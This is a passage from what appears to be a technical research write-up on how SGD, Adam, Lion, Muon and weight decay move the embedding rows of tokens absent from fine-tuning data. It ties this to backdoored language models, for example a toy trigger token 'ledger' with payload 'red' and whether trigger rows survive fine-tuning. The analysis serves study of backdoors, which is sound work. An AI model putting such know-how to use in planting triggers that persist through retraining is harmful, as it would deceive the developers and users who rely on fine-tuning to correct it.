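In the first experiment, freezing the rare tokens' rows completely made the embeddings of the whole vocabulary spread more evenly over all directions. A score for this evenness, where 1 is perfectly even, rose from 0.29 to 0.74. The model became slightly better at predicting frequent tokens but much worse at predicting rare ones, as one would expect when their rows stay at their random starting values.

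Yu and colleagues then kept part (a) and switched off the others in turn. Removing (c) alone made little difference to the evenness score, which stood at 0.32. With (b) active, the perplexity of rare tokens (e raised to their average loss) was almost ten times as high as without it. They concluded that pushes from ordinary text were the main reason rare embeddings bunched together and pulled the others with them.

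An absent token's row gets parts (b) and (c) but never (a), the only part that ties a row to its token's actual use. However, the experiment concerns tokens that did occur, in a small model trained from scratch with Adam, and the results come from single runs.

The remedy that Yu and colleagues proposed also matters for backdoors, though it was not designed to address them. It multiplies the output layer's pushes on a rare token's row by a factor based on how often the token has appeared recently. In a 24-layer model, it cut the perplexity of rare tokens from 439 to 75, while overall perplexity stayed at 15.51. The factor is zero for a token that never appears. If a developer used the method to fine-tune a tied model, the rows of absent tokens would therefore get no gradient from the output layer, and so no gradient at all.

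### Drift during fine-tuning

Zhang, Li and Okumura (2024) provide the closest evidence on fine-tuning in *Reconsidering Degeneration of Token Embeddings with Definitions for Encoder-based Pre-trained Language Models*. They fine-tuned BART-large, a model that reads a text with one network and writes its output with another, on several datasets. They sorted its 50,265 tokens by whether each appeared in the dataset, and plotted the embeddings in two dimensions before and after fine-tuning. BART uses its input embedding matrix to score the vocabulary when it summarises, but it does not score the vocabulary when it classifies.

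The table lists their observations next to each run's number of updates multiplied by its peak learning rate, a rough measure of how far the run could move a weight.

| Dataset | Task | Updates × peak learning rate | Change in the plotted embeddings |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNN/Daily Mail news | summarisation | 20,000 × 0.00003 = 0.60 | appearing and absent tokens drift into different regions |
| Y-BIGPATENT patents | summarisation | 92,880 × 0.00003 = 2.79 | appearing and absent tokens drift into different regions |
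| BillSum legislation | summarisation | 21,320 × 0.00003 = 0.64 | two clusters move closer together |
| XSum news | summarisation | 15,000 × 0.00003 = 0.45 | minimal |
| QQP question pairs | classification | 113,920 × 0.00001 = 1.14 | none |
| RTE inference | classification | 1,020 × 0.00001 = 0.01 | none |

Zhang and colleagues suggest that the classification runs show no drift because they lack tying and because tokens occur less often in their datasets. The RTE run may have been too short. Run length doesn't explain the result for QQP, which could have moved weights almost twice as far as the CNN/Daily Mail run, so comparing these two runs gives some evidence that tying contributes to drift. But embeddings hardly drifted in the XSum run despite tying, and the tasks differ in many other ways.

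The plots also do not show which rows moved. Two groups can separate because the rows for absent tokens shift, because the other rows shift, or both, and a two-dimensional plot does not give the distance each row moved. Measuring that distance for absent tokens, in a tied and an untied copy of the same model, would show whether their rows moved in each.

If the absent rows did move visibly, plain SGD cannot be the reason. With a probability of 0.0000001 and a hidden-state entry of 1, SGD would have shifted an entry in an absent row by at most 0.00000006 over the CNN/Daily Mail run. Label smoothing of 0.1 would raise this only to about 0.000001. Neither shift would be visible in a plot. Zhang and colleagues trained with Adam, whose steps can be much larger.

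## How does Adam change the picture?

Adam can move an embedding row much further than SGD because it rescales each weight's gradient before taking a step. In an untied model, the input row of an absent token does not move if fine-tuning starts with a fresh optimiser, but the row of a token that occurs even once keeps moving for dozens of steps afterwards. In a tied model, an absent token's row receives a tiny gradient from the output layer, which Adam can turn into a visible shift.

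*Can Muon Fine-tune Adam-Pretrained Models?* (2026) describes Adam as the dominant optimiser for both pretraining and fine-tuning. AdamW is its version with weight decay.

### The update rule

Kingma and Ba (2014) introduced the optimiser in *Adam*. For every weight it keeps two running averages, which both start at zero. If g is the current gradient, each step computes

m = β₁ × previous m + (1 − β₁) × g

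v = β₂ × previous v + (1 − β₂) × g²

The first moment, m, is an average of recent gradients. The second moment, v, is an average of their squares, so √v measures their typical size. The decay constants β₁ and β₂ set how quickly older gradients lose weight in these averages. Kingma and Ba's defaults are 0.9 and 0.999, though many language-model developers use 0.95 for β₂.

Because the averages start at zero, they are too small early in a run. At step t, Adam corrects this by dividing m by 1 − β₁ᵗ and v by 1 − β₂ᵗ. It then updates the weight with the corrected values:

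new weight = old weight − learning rate × m / (√v + ε)

The constant ε, or epsilon, is usually 0.00000001 and prevents division by zero.

If every gradient were a thousand times larger, m and √v would both be a thousand times larger and the step would stay the same, apart from the effect of epsilon. On the first step, the bias-corrected m is g and the bias-corrected √v is |g|, so every weight with a non-zero gradient moves by almost exactly the learning rate.

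In the untied toy model, one step of SGD with a learning rate of 0.1 moved the output row of "ledger" from (−0.5, −0.5) to (−0.506, −0.501). At the same learning rate, one step of Adam would move it to (−0.6, −0.6), although the gradient was only (0.060, 0.015).

### When the gradient is always zero

For the input row of an absent token in an untied model, g is zero at every step. If m and v start at zero, they remain zero, and the update is the learning rate times 0 / (0 + ε), which is zero. Without weight decay, Adam therefore leaves the row unchanged, as SGD does.

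The optimiser's running averages usually start at zero, because model releases rarely include them and someone who fine-tunes a downloaded model starts with new ones. A developer who resumes an interrupted run, or moves to a new dataset without resetting the optimiser, may carry over a non-zero m for a token's row. The row then moves even if the token never occurs in the new data.

### After a single occurrence

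Suppose a token occurs once, late in a run, and its input row has had no gradient before. At that step, m becomes (1 − β₁) × g and v becomes (1 − β₂) × g². The gradient is zero from then on, but the row continues to move because m is only multiplied by β₁ at each step. The √v in the denominator also shrinks, by a factor of √β₂ per step.

Kingma and Ba give the size of the first step, which is (1 − β₁) / √(1 − β₂) learning rates. They do not add up the later ones, so the total here is our own calculation. Each step is β₁ / √β₂ times the one before, which makes the steps a geometric series:

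total movement = learning rate × [(1 − β₁) / √(1 − β₂)] / [1 − β₁ / √β₂]

With β₁ = 0.9 and β₂ = 0.999, the first step is 3.16 times the learning rate, and each later step is 0.9005 times the previous one. The steps add up to 3.16 / 0.0995, or about 32 times the learning rate. With β₂ = 0.95, the total is about 6 times the learning rate.

| Steps taken, counting the occurrence | Movement with β₂ = 0.999 | Movement with β₂ = 0.95 |
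|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.2 learning rates | 0.4 learning rates |
| 10 | 20.6 | 3.2 |
| 20 | 27.9 | 4.7 |
| 50 | 31.6 | 5.7 |
| no limit | 31.8 | 5.8 |

About 90% of the movement happens on steps whose batches do not contain the token. With β₂ = 0.999, the total movement at the reference run's learning rate is 0.00064 per entry, about 2% of an entry of size 0.03. With β₂ = 0.95, it is 0.00012, or 0.4%.

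The gradient g does not appear in the formula, so an entry with a gradient of 0.0001 moves as far as one with a gradient of 1, as long as the gradient is large enough for epsilon not to matter. SGD would move the entry with the smaller gradient by 0.000000002, about 300,000 times less than Adam does. Adam also changes the direction of the update, because it moves every entry of the row up or down by the same amount. The update therefore depends only on the signs of the entries in that one gradient, not on their relative sizes.

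The figure of 32 learning rates applies only after Adam's bias corrections for the early steps have faded. They have not faded by the end of a fresh run of 1,000 steps with β₂ = 0.999, so a single occurrence of a token in the second half of the run moves its embedding row by about 20 to 25 learning rates. A single occurrence on the first step moves it by about 6.

Further occurrences add less movement while v still reflects the earlier gradients, which it does for about 1,000 steps when β₂ = 0.999. If an identical gradient comes 100 steps after the first, v is still high, so the second gradient adds a movement of about 23 times the learning rate instead of 32. If the second gradient has the opposite sign, it undoes most of the first movement.

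A similar sum gives the effect of a carried-over optimizer state. If a token's gradient was steady before the token disappeared from the data, m and √v are equal in size, and the token's embedding row moves a further distance of 9 times the learning rate with β₂ = 0.999, or 12 times with β₂ = 0.95. The distance is shorter if the gradient fluctuated.

Common training software applies leftover momentum to the embedding rows of absent tokens. In Keras, momentum also applies to rows that the forward pass did not use, according to the library's optimiser documentation, *Adam*. In PyTorch, an optimiser skips a matrix that has no gradient, such as a frozen one, but takes an ordinary step when the gradient exists and is zero. An absent token's row belongs to a matrix with a gradient, so its leftover momentum still moves it.

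### When the gradient is tiny but not zero

The output layer gives an absent token's row a tiny gradient at every step, whether or not the output matrix shares its weights with the input embeddings.

Suppose one entry of this gradient has a constant value g above zero. The corrected m is then g and the corrected √v is also g, so each step is

learning rate × g / (g + ε)

When g is much larger than epsilon, the fraction is close to 1 and the step is almost a full learning rate. When g is much smaller, the step is roughly g / ε learning rates and shrinks with g. For a hidden-state entry of 1, g equals the token's probability, and we can compute the movement over the reference run:

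| Probability of the absent token | Movement under SGD | Movement under Adam | Adam's share of an entry of 0.03 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁵ | 2 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.020 | 67% |
| 10⁻⁷ | 2 × 10⁻⁹ | 0.018 | 61% |
| 10⁻⁸ | 2 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 0.010 | 33% |
| 10⁻⁹ | 2 × 10⁻¹¹ | 0.0018 | 6% |
| 10⁻¹⁰ | 2 × 10⁻¹² | 0.0002 | 0.7% |

At a probability of 10⁻⁷, Adam moves the row about nine million times as far as SGD. Epsilon has a large effect in this range, and its default differs between libraries. Keras sets epsilon to 10⁻⁷ and adds it before correcting v for bias, which reduces the movement at that probability from 0.018 to about 0.007.

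These figures are upper limits for two reasons. The first is that the gradient may change sign from step to step. If its size is constant and its sign is random, each entry follows a random walk. After 1,000 steps, an entry has typically moved √1,000, or about 32, times the learning rate, a distance of 0.0006. If the gradient is instead positive on 60% of steps and negative on 40%, the entry moves a fifth of the upper limit, or about 0.004.

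Large batches make the gradient's sign steadier, because averaging 16,384 independent positions shrinks the random part of the gradient by a factor of 128 but leaves the component that the hidden states share. The real reduction is probably smaller, since a rare token may get most of its probability from a few positions.

The other reason is that the movement lowers the token's probability. With 2,048 hidden entries of size 1 that never change sign, one full-sized step lowers the token's score by 2,048 × 0.00002, or 0.04, and its probability would halve in about 17 steps. The gradient then falls while √v still reflects the larger gradients of earlier steps, so the steps shrink. By a rough estimate, an entry would move by 0.0025 instead of 0.018 over the reference run, and the token's score would fall by about 5, compared with 0.000004 under SGD. If only a few entries keep their signs, the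 score falls more slowly and the distance those entries move can be closer to 0.018.

Adam also makes the updates to absent tokens' rows more similar. If one token is ten times as probable as another, its row moves ten times as far under SGD, but the two rows move nearly the same distance under Adam as long as their gradients exceed epsilon. The shifts have the same sign in every coordinate where the shared component of the hidden states dominates.

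This could explain the drift that Zhang and colleagues saw when they fine-tuned BART for summarisation. In the CNN/Daily Mail run, Adam could in principle have moved an absent entry by up to about 0.5. But the limit for the XSum run is about three quarters as high, and its embeddings barely drifted, so the limit is a poor guide to the actual movement.

### Why Adam makes rare tokens too improbable

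Kar (2026), in *Why Adaptive Optimizers Underestimate Rare Tokens*, worked out how this rescaling affects a token's score over a long training run. The analysis starts with sign descent, an optimiser that uses only the sign of the gradient and moves every weight by exactly the learning rate at each step. Adam behaves like this when gradients are steady and well above epsilon.

Kar's model has no context. It stores one score per token, and the softmax of these scores is its prediction for every position. If a token does not occur in a batch, the gradient for its score equals its predicted probability, which is always positive, so sign descent lowers the score by one learning rate. If the token does occur, the score rises by at most one learning rate. For a token that appears in a fraction π of batches, the expected change per step is therefore at most

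−learning rate × (1 − 2π)

The score of any token that appears in fewer than half of the batches keeps falling. The score of an absent token (π = 0) falls by exactly the learning rate at each step, whereas under SGD the fall would slow as the token's probability approached zero. Part of the fall is common to much of the vocabulary, and a shift shared by all tokens does not change any probability.

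Adam settles on a probability for rare tokens that is below their true frequency. Kar proves this for RMSProp, which is essentially Adam without the first moment. When a rare token occurs, its score gets a large upward gradient, but v, the running average of squared gradients, jumps at the same moment and shrinks the step. Over the following batches the score gets small downward gradients, and these steps grow as v decays. When the predicted probability equals the token's true frequency, the downward steps together outweigh the upward one, so the score falls until they balance.

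For a token that appears exactly once every N steps, Kar derives the balance point in terms of κ = N × (1 − β₂), which compares the gap between occurrences with the memory of v. When N is large, the ratio of the token's final probability to its true frequency is

κ / (2 × (e^(κ/2) − 1))

The ratio is 0.98 for κ = 0.1, 0.77 for κ = 1, 0.22 for κ = 5 and 0.03 for κ = 10. Lowering the learning rate does not help, because it shrinks the upward and downward steps equally.

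A token with a frequency of one in a million appears about once in 61 steps when each batch has 16,384 tokens. For this token, the formula gives a ratio of 0.98 with β₂ = 0.999 but only 0.42 with β₂ = 0.95. A fine-tune of 1,000 steps may end long before the token reaches that level. Kar expects the problem to affect more of the vocabulary in fine-tuning than in pretraining, because fine-tuning batches are usually smaller.

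In real data, tokens arrive at irregular intervals, which makes the bias worse. In simulations with random arrivals and κ near 5, the final probability was about 3% of the true frequency, compared with the formula's prediction of 22%.

### Kar's small language model

Kar also trained a small language model on artificial text generated by a random process over 2,048 tokens, in which each token depends only on the previous one. The model's vocabulary had 4,096 tokens, so half of them never occurred in the text. Its input and output embeddings were untied, and each row had 64 entries. Training lasted 20,000 steps, with 256 predictions per batch.

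The table gives the average log-probability of the unused tokens after training and the corresponding probability. The last column compares the probability of rare tokens (those expected fewer than 0.05 times per batch) with their frequency in the data.

| Optimiser | Log-probability of unused tokens | As a probability | Rare tokens: probability / frequency |
|---|---|---|---|
| SGD with momentum | −13.5 | 1.4 × 10⁻⁶ | 0.80 |
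| Adam, β₂ = 0.95 | −27.4 | 1.3 × 10⁻¹² | 0.07 |
| Adam, β₂ = 0.999 | −21.7 | 3.8 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 0.94 |
| AMSGrad, β₂ = 0.95 | −16.4 | 7.5 × 10⁻⁸ | 0.87 |
| Coupled Adam, β₂ = 0.95 | −13.2 | 1.8 × 10⁻⁶ | 0.84 |

Adam with β₂ = 0.95 made the unused tokens about a million times less probable than SGD did. AMSGrad, which uses the largest v so far instead of the current one, removed most of this difference. Coupled Adam, which gives all tokens the same v, removed all of it. The ratio of 0.80 for SGD reflects unfinished training, since SGD has no bias at its balance point. Smaller deviations from 1 therefore mean little.

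The correct probability for absent tokens is zero, so a low probability is not a fault. Adam with β₂ = 0.95 fit the true process less well than SGD, but Kar does not isolate how much of this difference came from rare tokens. For backdoors, the result mainly confirms that Adam can change the output side of an absent token far more than SGD can.

Kar doesn't measure what happens to an input row, because the model's input and output embeddings were untied. The theory covers a single score per token, with β₁ and epsilon set to zero, and all the experiments are small and synthetic. Kar leaves open whether the effect is measurable in large language models.

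### Which optimisers preserve the average row

The output layer's gradients add up to zero across the vocabulary, as the tied toy model showed. SGD multiplies them all by the same number, so its updates also add up to zero, and only weight decay can move the average output row. Adam divides each gradient by a different √v, so its updates no longer add up to zero.

Kar proves that SGD, SGD with momentum, Shampoo, Muon and Coupled Adam all preserve the average output row, while Adam, RMSProp, AMSGrad, Adafactor, Lion and sign descent do not. In a check with 512 classes, 128 of which never occurred, 300 training steps moved the average row by less than 10⁻¹⁵ under every optimiser in the first group. Under the others it moved by between 0.36 and 1.4, though these sizes depend on the learning rates. In an untied model without weight decay, adding the same vector to every output row leaves the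 predictions unchanged, but in a tied model it also shifts the input embeddings.

Stollenwerk and Stollenwerk (2025), in *Better Embeddings with Coupled Adam*, had already identified this as a cause of a well-known problem, in which the embeddings of a trained model cluster in one region away from the origin. They measured v in several models during training and found that its average for a token's row was roughly proportional to the token's frequency. Adam divides by √v, so a token that is 10,000 times rarer than another has an effective learning rate about 100 times as high. This fits Yu and colleagues' finding that pushes on rare tokens' rows drive the clustering, and explains why those pushes have such a large effect.

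Their remedy, Coupled Adam, replaces the separate v of each token with the average over the vocabulary, calculated separately for each column of the embedding matrix. They trained tied models of up to 760 million weights three times with each optimiser. For models with 125 million weights trained on 20 billion tokens, switching to Coupled Adam reduced the length of the average row from 2.14 to 0.11 and the test loss from 3.03 to 2.97.

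The benefit for larger models depended on the amount of data. The shorter runs used close to the amount that makes the best use of a given computing budget, and the longer runs used four times as much.

| Weights | Training tokens | Test loss, Adam | Test loss, Coupled Adam | Length of average row, Adam | Length of average row, Coupled Adam |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 billion | 26 billion | 2.433 | 2.448 | 0.67 | 0.05 |
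| 2.6 billion | 52 billion | 2.257 | 2.273 | 0.68 | 0.10 |
| 1.3 billion | 105 billion | 2.278 | 2.277 | 0.87 | 0.23 |
| 2.6 billion | 210 billion | 2.131 | 2.129 | 0.96 | 0.49 |

Coupled Adam was slightly worse in the shorter runs and barely better in the longer ones. Each setting had a single run, so the differences of 0.001 and 0.002 could be noise. The reduction in the shared shift is much clearer. Stollenwerk and Stollenwerk suspect that tying causes the remaining shift, but they did not test this.

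They also tried plain SGD with momentum for the embeddings alone. It needed a learning rate 300 to 400 times that of the other weights. It removed the shared shift almost completely, but the test loss was higher than with Coupled Adam.

None of these studies fine-tuned a model with Coupled Adam and measured the embedding rows of tokens absent from the data, but we can estimate the effect. Stollenwerk and Stollenwerk put the average v at about 2 × 10⁻⁹ in their small models, which makes the shared √v about 0.000045. With a steady gradient of 10⁻⁷, each step would then be 0.002 times the learning rate. Over the reference run, the entry would move by 0.000045, about 400 times less than under ordinary Adam.

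### Versions of Adam that skip absent rows

Some versions of Adam save time by skipping the rows of tokens that are not in the batch. PyTorch's *SparseAdam*, for example, updates the moments and weights only where the gradient has an entry, according to its documentation. An absent token's row then stays fixed even if the optimiser carries over momentum from earlier training.

A token that occurs once gets a single step, because the optimiser skips its row on all later batches. Late in a run with β₂ = 0.999, that step is 3.2 learning rates, a tenth of the total distance the row would move under ordinary Adam. The moments do not decay while the token is absent. If it occurs again 500 steps later, the next step still includes 90% of the old first moment m, which under ordinary Adam would have decayed to almost nothing.

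PyTorch's SparseAdam only accepts gradients in a sparse format, which lists the affected rows and omits the others. It raises an error for any other gradient. A tied embedding matrix gets a gradient for every row from the output layer, so SparseAdam cannot train it.

LazyAdam works on the same principle. According to TensorFlow's documentation, it updates the running averages only for the rows in the current batch, and its results may differ from those of the original algorithm. NVIDIA offers an adapted version, *merlin.models.tf.LazyAdam*, in Merlin, its library for recommender systems. These systems often have huge embedding tables, and each batch uses only a small part of them. Language-model fine-tuning normally uses ordinary Adam or AdamW, so a training run does not necessarily skip absent rows.

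### Lion

Lion keeps a running average of gradients but no second moment. Chen, Liang and colleagues (2023), in *Symbolic Discovery of Optimization Algorithms*, found it through an automated search over possible optimisers. By default, its rule without weight decay is

new weight = old weight − learning rate × sign(0.9 × m + 0.1 × g)

after which m becomes 0.99 × m + 0.01 × g. Chen and colleagues define the sign operation so that every update has the same size, and recommend a lower learning rate than for Adam because these updates are large.

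If m and g are both zero, the sign is zero and the row does not move. But after a single occurrence, m shrinks by 1% per step and never changes sign, so the row keeps taking full-sized steps. In 32-bit arithmetic, m would take thousands of steps to become too small to store. If a token occurs only at step 100 of a 1,000-step run, each entry of its input row in an untied model moves by 901 times the learning rate, compared with at most 32 times under Adam. At a tenth of the reference learning rate, the 901 steps move each entry by 0.0018, or 6% of an entry of 0.03.

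In a tied model, the output layer also pushes on the token's embedding, which can eventually reverse its movement. Suppose a token is the correct answer once in a batch of 16,384 predictions and otherwise has a probability of 10⁻⁷, with a hidden-state entry fixed at 1. The pull from that one occurrence outweighs the push for about 170 steps. After that, the update changes sign and the corresponding embedding entry moves back at full speed.

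Unlike Adam, Lion has no epsilon, so an absent token in a tied model gets full-sized steps however small its probability. With Adam, a token with a probability of 10⁻¹⁰ gets steps of about a hundredth of the learning rate.

### Muon

Muon updates a whole matrix at once. It collects gradients in a momentum matrix and approximately orthogonalises that matrix, which makes the update about equally strong in every direction the matrix covers. *Gram Newton-Schulz* describes Muon as becoming the optimiser of choice for models such as Kimi K2 Thinking and GLM-5.

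The calculation repeatedly replaces the matrix X with

X × (aI + b XᵀX + c (XᵀX)²)

where a, b and c are fixed numbers and I is the identity matrix. Each row of the result is the old row multiplied by the matrix in brackets. A row of zeros therefore stays a row of zeros, and the input row of an absent token in an untied model does not move if its momentum starts at zero.

Small rows also tend to stay small under Muon. If the momentum matrix has the rows (3, 0), (0, 4) and (0.0003, 0), exact orthogonalisation gives (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.0001, 0). Adam would scale the non-zero entry of the last row to nearly 1 if its gradient were steady. Muon can enlarge a small row only in directions where the whole matrix has small singular values.

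Most developers who use Muon still train the embeddings with AdamW, as PyTorch's official *Muon* documentation recommends. However, the documentation's sample code selects every two-dimensional weight matrix for Muon, so a developer who copied it would train the embedding matrix with Muon too.

Two new optimisers extend Muon to the embeddings and restore full-sized steps for small gradients. *AF-Muon* (Lagzian, Halvachi and colleagues, 2026) introduces one for tied models. The optimiser normalises each row of the momentum separately and limits how much of the update can fall on a few entries. Once the output layer has given every entry in an absent token's row some momentum, the row's update has the same overall length as a common token's.

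*MuonIO* (Ma, Luo and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar rule for both tied and untied models. It divides each row of the momentum by the row's length, or by a small constant if the length is smaller. An untied input row with no momentum does not change, but a row whose token occurred once keeps taking steps of the same relative length until its momentum falls below the constant.

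## What does weight decay do to a row that receives no gradient?

Weight decay shrinks even weights that get no gradient, such as those in the input row of an absent token in an untied model. In a short fine-tune with AdamW, it shortens the row very slightly without changing its direction. An older form of weight decay can shrink a typical entry by more than half over the same run. Pretraining lasts so much longer that even AdamW can shrink an unused row to a few trillionths of its original length.

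### Two rules with one name

The older form is the L2 penalty. It adds the sum of all squared weights, multiplied by half a small coefficient λ (lambda), to the loss. The gradient for each weight then gains an extra term, λ × weight, which goes through the optimiser like any other gradient. Decoupled weight decay leaves the loss alone and shrinks the weights separately:

new weight = (1 − learning rate × λ) × old weight − step computed from the gradient

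Under SGD the two rules have the same effect. In *Decoupled Weight Decay Regularization*, Loshchilov and Hutter (2017) proved this and showed that no choice of penalty coefficient makes the rules equivalent under optimisers like Adam. They proposed AdamW, which is Adam with decoupled decay. They also noted that common software implemented the penalty but often called it weight decay, so a setting with that name may mean either rule.

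In the untied toy model, with a learning rate of 0.1 and a λ of 0.01, weight decay multiplies the input row of "ledger" by 0.999 at each step. After 1,000 steps, the row has shrunk from (−1.0, −1.0) to (−0.368, −0.368). If the output rows stay the same, the probability that the payload "red" follows "ledger" falls from 0.67 to 0.44, but "red" is still the most likely next token.

### Decoupled decay over the reference run

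Real fine-tunes have far lower learning rates. *Effects of Parameter Norm Growth During Transformer Training* (2020) describes a λ of 0.01 as a common choice and as PyTorch's default for AdamW. With that λ, each step of the reference run multiplies the row by 1 − 0.00002 × 0.01, or 0.9999998. A thousand steps shrink the row by 0.02%, which takes a typical entry from 0.03 to 0.029994. Halving the row would take about 3.5 million steps.

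Weight decay shrinks every entry by the same percentage, so the row keeps its direction. For any learning rate schedule, the row's final length is close to its starting length times e^(−λ × sum of the learning rates over all steps).

Loshchilov and Hutter's original formula multiplies λ by a schedule factor instead of by the learning rate. With a factor of 1 and a λ of 0.01, it would shrink a row by 1% per step, so developers cannot reuse a λ from one convention in the other.

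### An L2 penalty inside Adam

The penalty is the only source of gradient for the input row of an absent token. With a λ of 0.01, an entry of 0.03 gets a gradient of 0.0003. Adam divides the gradient by the gradient's recent size, so λ cancels out and the entry moves towards zero by about one learning rate per step. Over the reference run, this removes up to 0.02 of the original 0.03.

The actual figure depends on β₂, because the penalty's gradient falls as the entry shrinks while the second moment still reflects earlier, larger gradients.

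| Rule | Typical entry after the reference run, starting from 0.03 |
|---|---|
| Decoupled decay, λ = 0.01 | 0.029994 |
| Decoupled decay, λ = 0.1 | 0.02994 |
| L2 penalty with SGD, λ = 0.01 | 0.029994 |
| L2 penalty inside Adam, β₂ = 0.999 | about 0.013 |
| L2 penalty inside Adam, β₂ = 0.95 | about 0.010 |

The penalty inside Adam also changes the row's direction, because it shrinks large and small entries by the same absolute amount. With β₂ = 0.95, 500 steps turn a row of (0.03, 0.015) into roughly (0.02, 0.005), so the first entry goes from twice as large as the second to four times as large.

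Rows of common tokens lose much less. As Loshchilov and Hutter point out, Adam divides the penalty by the typical size of the whole gradient, so weights with large gradients from the loss get little regularisation. If those gradients are typically 0.003 in size, the penalty of 0.0003 moves an entry by only a tenth of the learning rate per step. The old rule therefore acts most strongly on the rows of tokens that the data do not contain. In a tied model, the penalty would also be much larger than the output layer's gradient for an absent token, which is about 10⁻⁷ in the reference run.

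### What a change of length does

Most current language models are not very sensitive to the length of a single input row. Before each layer processes a vector, it normalises it, commonly with RMSNorm, which computes

normalised vector = vector / √(mean of its squared entries + floor)

and then multiplies each entry by a learned weight. The floor is a small constant, usually 10⁻⁶ or 10⁻⁵, that prevents division by zero. With a floor of 10⁻⁶, a row whose entries all equal 0.03 comes out with entries of 0.999. If decay halves the row, they come out as 0.998.

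The row's length still matters a little, because each layer adds its result to the unnormalised vector. Suppose the input row is (1, 0) and the first layer adds (0, 1). The sum is (1, 1), at an angle of 45 degrees. Halving the row gives (0.5, 1), at 63 degrees, so later layers receive a vector pointing in a different direction. Shrinking the row by 0.02%, as in the reference run, turns the sum by less than a hundredth of a degree. Decoupled decay during an ordinary fine-tune therefore barely changes what a trigger's row contributes.

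### Frozen rows that moved

Weight decay can change a row even when its gradient is zero. *In-Place Indic Tokenizer Expansion and Continual Pretraining of Nemotron-3-Nano-30B-A3B* (Benki, Pasunuti and colleagues, 2026) describes how a team at the Indian company Gnani.AI added 32,000 tokens for eight Indian languages to an untied NVIDIA model that already had 131,072. The team first trained only the new input and output rows, and set the gradients of all the old rows to zero to keep them fixed. After 8,000 steps, the old rows had still drifted by about 4%. The team traced the drift to AdamW's weight decay and stopped it by restoring the old rows after every step.

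The formula can reproduce the drift. *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (Raj, Pasunuti and colleagues, 2026), a longer report on the same project, gives a peak learning rate of 0.0001 for this stage. At a constant 0.0001, shrinking the rows by 4% over 8,000 steps requires a λ of about 0.05. A λ of 0.1, which the team used in later fine-tuning, also fits if the learning rate averaged half its peak. With a λ of 0.01, the rows would have shrunk by only 0.8%, even at the peak rate throughout.

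The training loss looked normal, but English performance collapsed. Raj and colleagues tracked English performance with HellaSwag, a test of choosing among four endings, where random guessing scores 25%.

| Stage | HellaSwag score |
|---|---|
| Original model | 79.0% |
| New rows added, before training them | 71.5% |
| Run in which the old rows drifted | 34.0% |
| Run on Indian-language text only | 50.0% |
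| Final run, with 10% English text | 79.0% |

Raj and colleagues blame the drift for the low of 34.0%. A 4% loss of length seems too small to cause this alone. If all the old output rows shrink by 4%, their scores for a given hidden state shrink by 4% too, and the old tokens keep their ranking. The 32,000 new output rows are another possible cause, because they compete with English tokens in every prediction and most of their training text was not English. Raj and colleagues give this explanation for the incomplete recovery to 50.0%. They also found a faulty new whitespace token that affected many English texts. Benki and colleagues call the runs a debugging sequence rather than a controlled comparison. The 4% drift is therefore good evidence of what decay does to rows without gradients, but the benchmark scores are weak evidence of how much harm it causes.

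### Near-zero rows after pretraining

Over a pretraining run, the small factors accumulate. Liu and colleagues write the length of an untied input row that never gets a gradient as a product over all T steps:

final length = starting length × (1 − η₁λ) × (1 − η₂λ) × … × (1 − η_Tλ)

where η₁, η₂ and so on are the learning rates at each step.

One test of the formula used four small Mamba models, one for each combination of tied or untied embeddings with or without weight decay on them. Each vocabulary included 500 tokens that never occurred in the data. In the untied model with decay, the input rows of all 500 tokens matched the formula to five significant digits. In the other three models, the rows kept their normal size. With 3,000 steps, a learning rate of 0.003 and a λ of 0.1, the formula leaves 41% of the original length, so the test confirmed the rate of shrinkage but did not produce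 near-zero rows.

OLMoE-1B-7B, a released untied model whose training data are public, has 251 near-zero input rows. Its pretraining took about 1.22 million steps with a λ of 0.1 and a peak learning rate of 0.0004. The products of learning rate and λ over those steps add up to about 26 or 27, so weight decay alone would multiply a row's length by about e^(−26.3), or 4 × 10⁻¹². All but one of the 251 rows have lengths between 3.23 × 10⁻¹² and 3.50 × 10⁻¹². A fine-tune like the reference run would have to be repeated about 130,000 times to shrink a row this far.

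Liu and colleagues also counted tokens in a sample of 364 million from the training data. None of the 251 tokens occurred, while every token that did occur had a row with a length between 0.11 and 0.60. The sample covers less than 0.01% of the 5.13 trillion tokens in the run, so the count alone cannot show that a token was absent from all of it. The lengths are stronger evidence, because their slight spread matches that expected from random starting values, and even one occurrence would normally have made a row much longer. The remaining row, with a length of 6.5 × 10⁻⁷, may belong to a token that occurred outside the sample.

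### How common near-zero rows are

Liu and colleagues surveyed 291 model repositories and counted the input rows shorter than 10⁻⁶. Some of these rows belong to tokens that no text can produce, such as unused padding at the end of a vocabulary. To exclude these tokens, they converted each token to text and back, alone and inside short phrases, and kept it only if they got the same token number back.

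| Type of model | Repositories | With reachable near-zero rows |
|---|---|---|
| Tied transformers | 80 | 0 |
| Tied gated or hybrid models | 21 | 0 |
| Untied transformers | 152 | 47 (31%) |
| Untied gated or hybrid models | 38 | 20 (53%) |

Near-zero rows appeared in 67 of the 190 untied repositories and none of the 101 tied ones. The 67 are not independent cases, because fine-tuned models inherit the rows of their base model and the list contains many versions of Llama 3 and Qwen2.5. The survey found no near-zero rows in other untied models, including DeepSeek-V3, Kimi-K2-Instruct and GLM-5.3.

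Many of the affected tokens are ordinary text. They include pieces of Telugu and Basque words in NVIDIA's Nemotron models, Mongolian words in Falcon-H1, and the markers that open and close a chat turn in Kimi-Linear-48B-Base. Usually only the input row is damaged. Of 979 affected tokens sampled, 92% had an output row at least 0.3 times as long as the median for their model.

### Why near-zero rows can stall later training

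A near-zero row does little harm in most transformers, but it can block learning in gated models. The reason is RMSNorm's floor. When a vector is much smaller than the square root of the floor, RMSNorm effectively divides by that square root, which is 0.001 for a floor of 10⁻⁶. This division multiplies the gradient passing back through it by up to 1,000.

In a transformer, this happens in one layer at most, provided other text comes before the token. The first attention layer averages information from earlier tokens and adds it at the current position, which brings the vector back to a normal size. Liu and colleagues replaced a row in Llama 3.1 8B with one of length 10⁻³⁰ and found that the largest gradient entry was between 56 and 98. A token with a near-zero row at the start of a text has no earlier tokens before it, so it can still cause huge gradients unless the software first inserts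 a beginning-of-text token.

Gated models such as Mamba keep a running memory of the text instead of attending to each earlier token. Many multiply what they read from memory by a gate computed from the current token. The usual gate function is zero at zero, so when a token's embedding is near zero, the gate is too, and almost nothing from memory reaches that token's position. The next layer then receives another tiny vector, and the gradient grows again.

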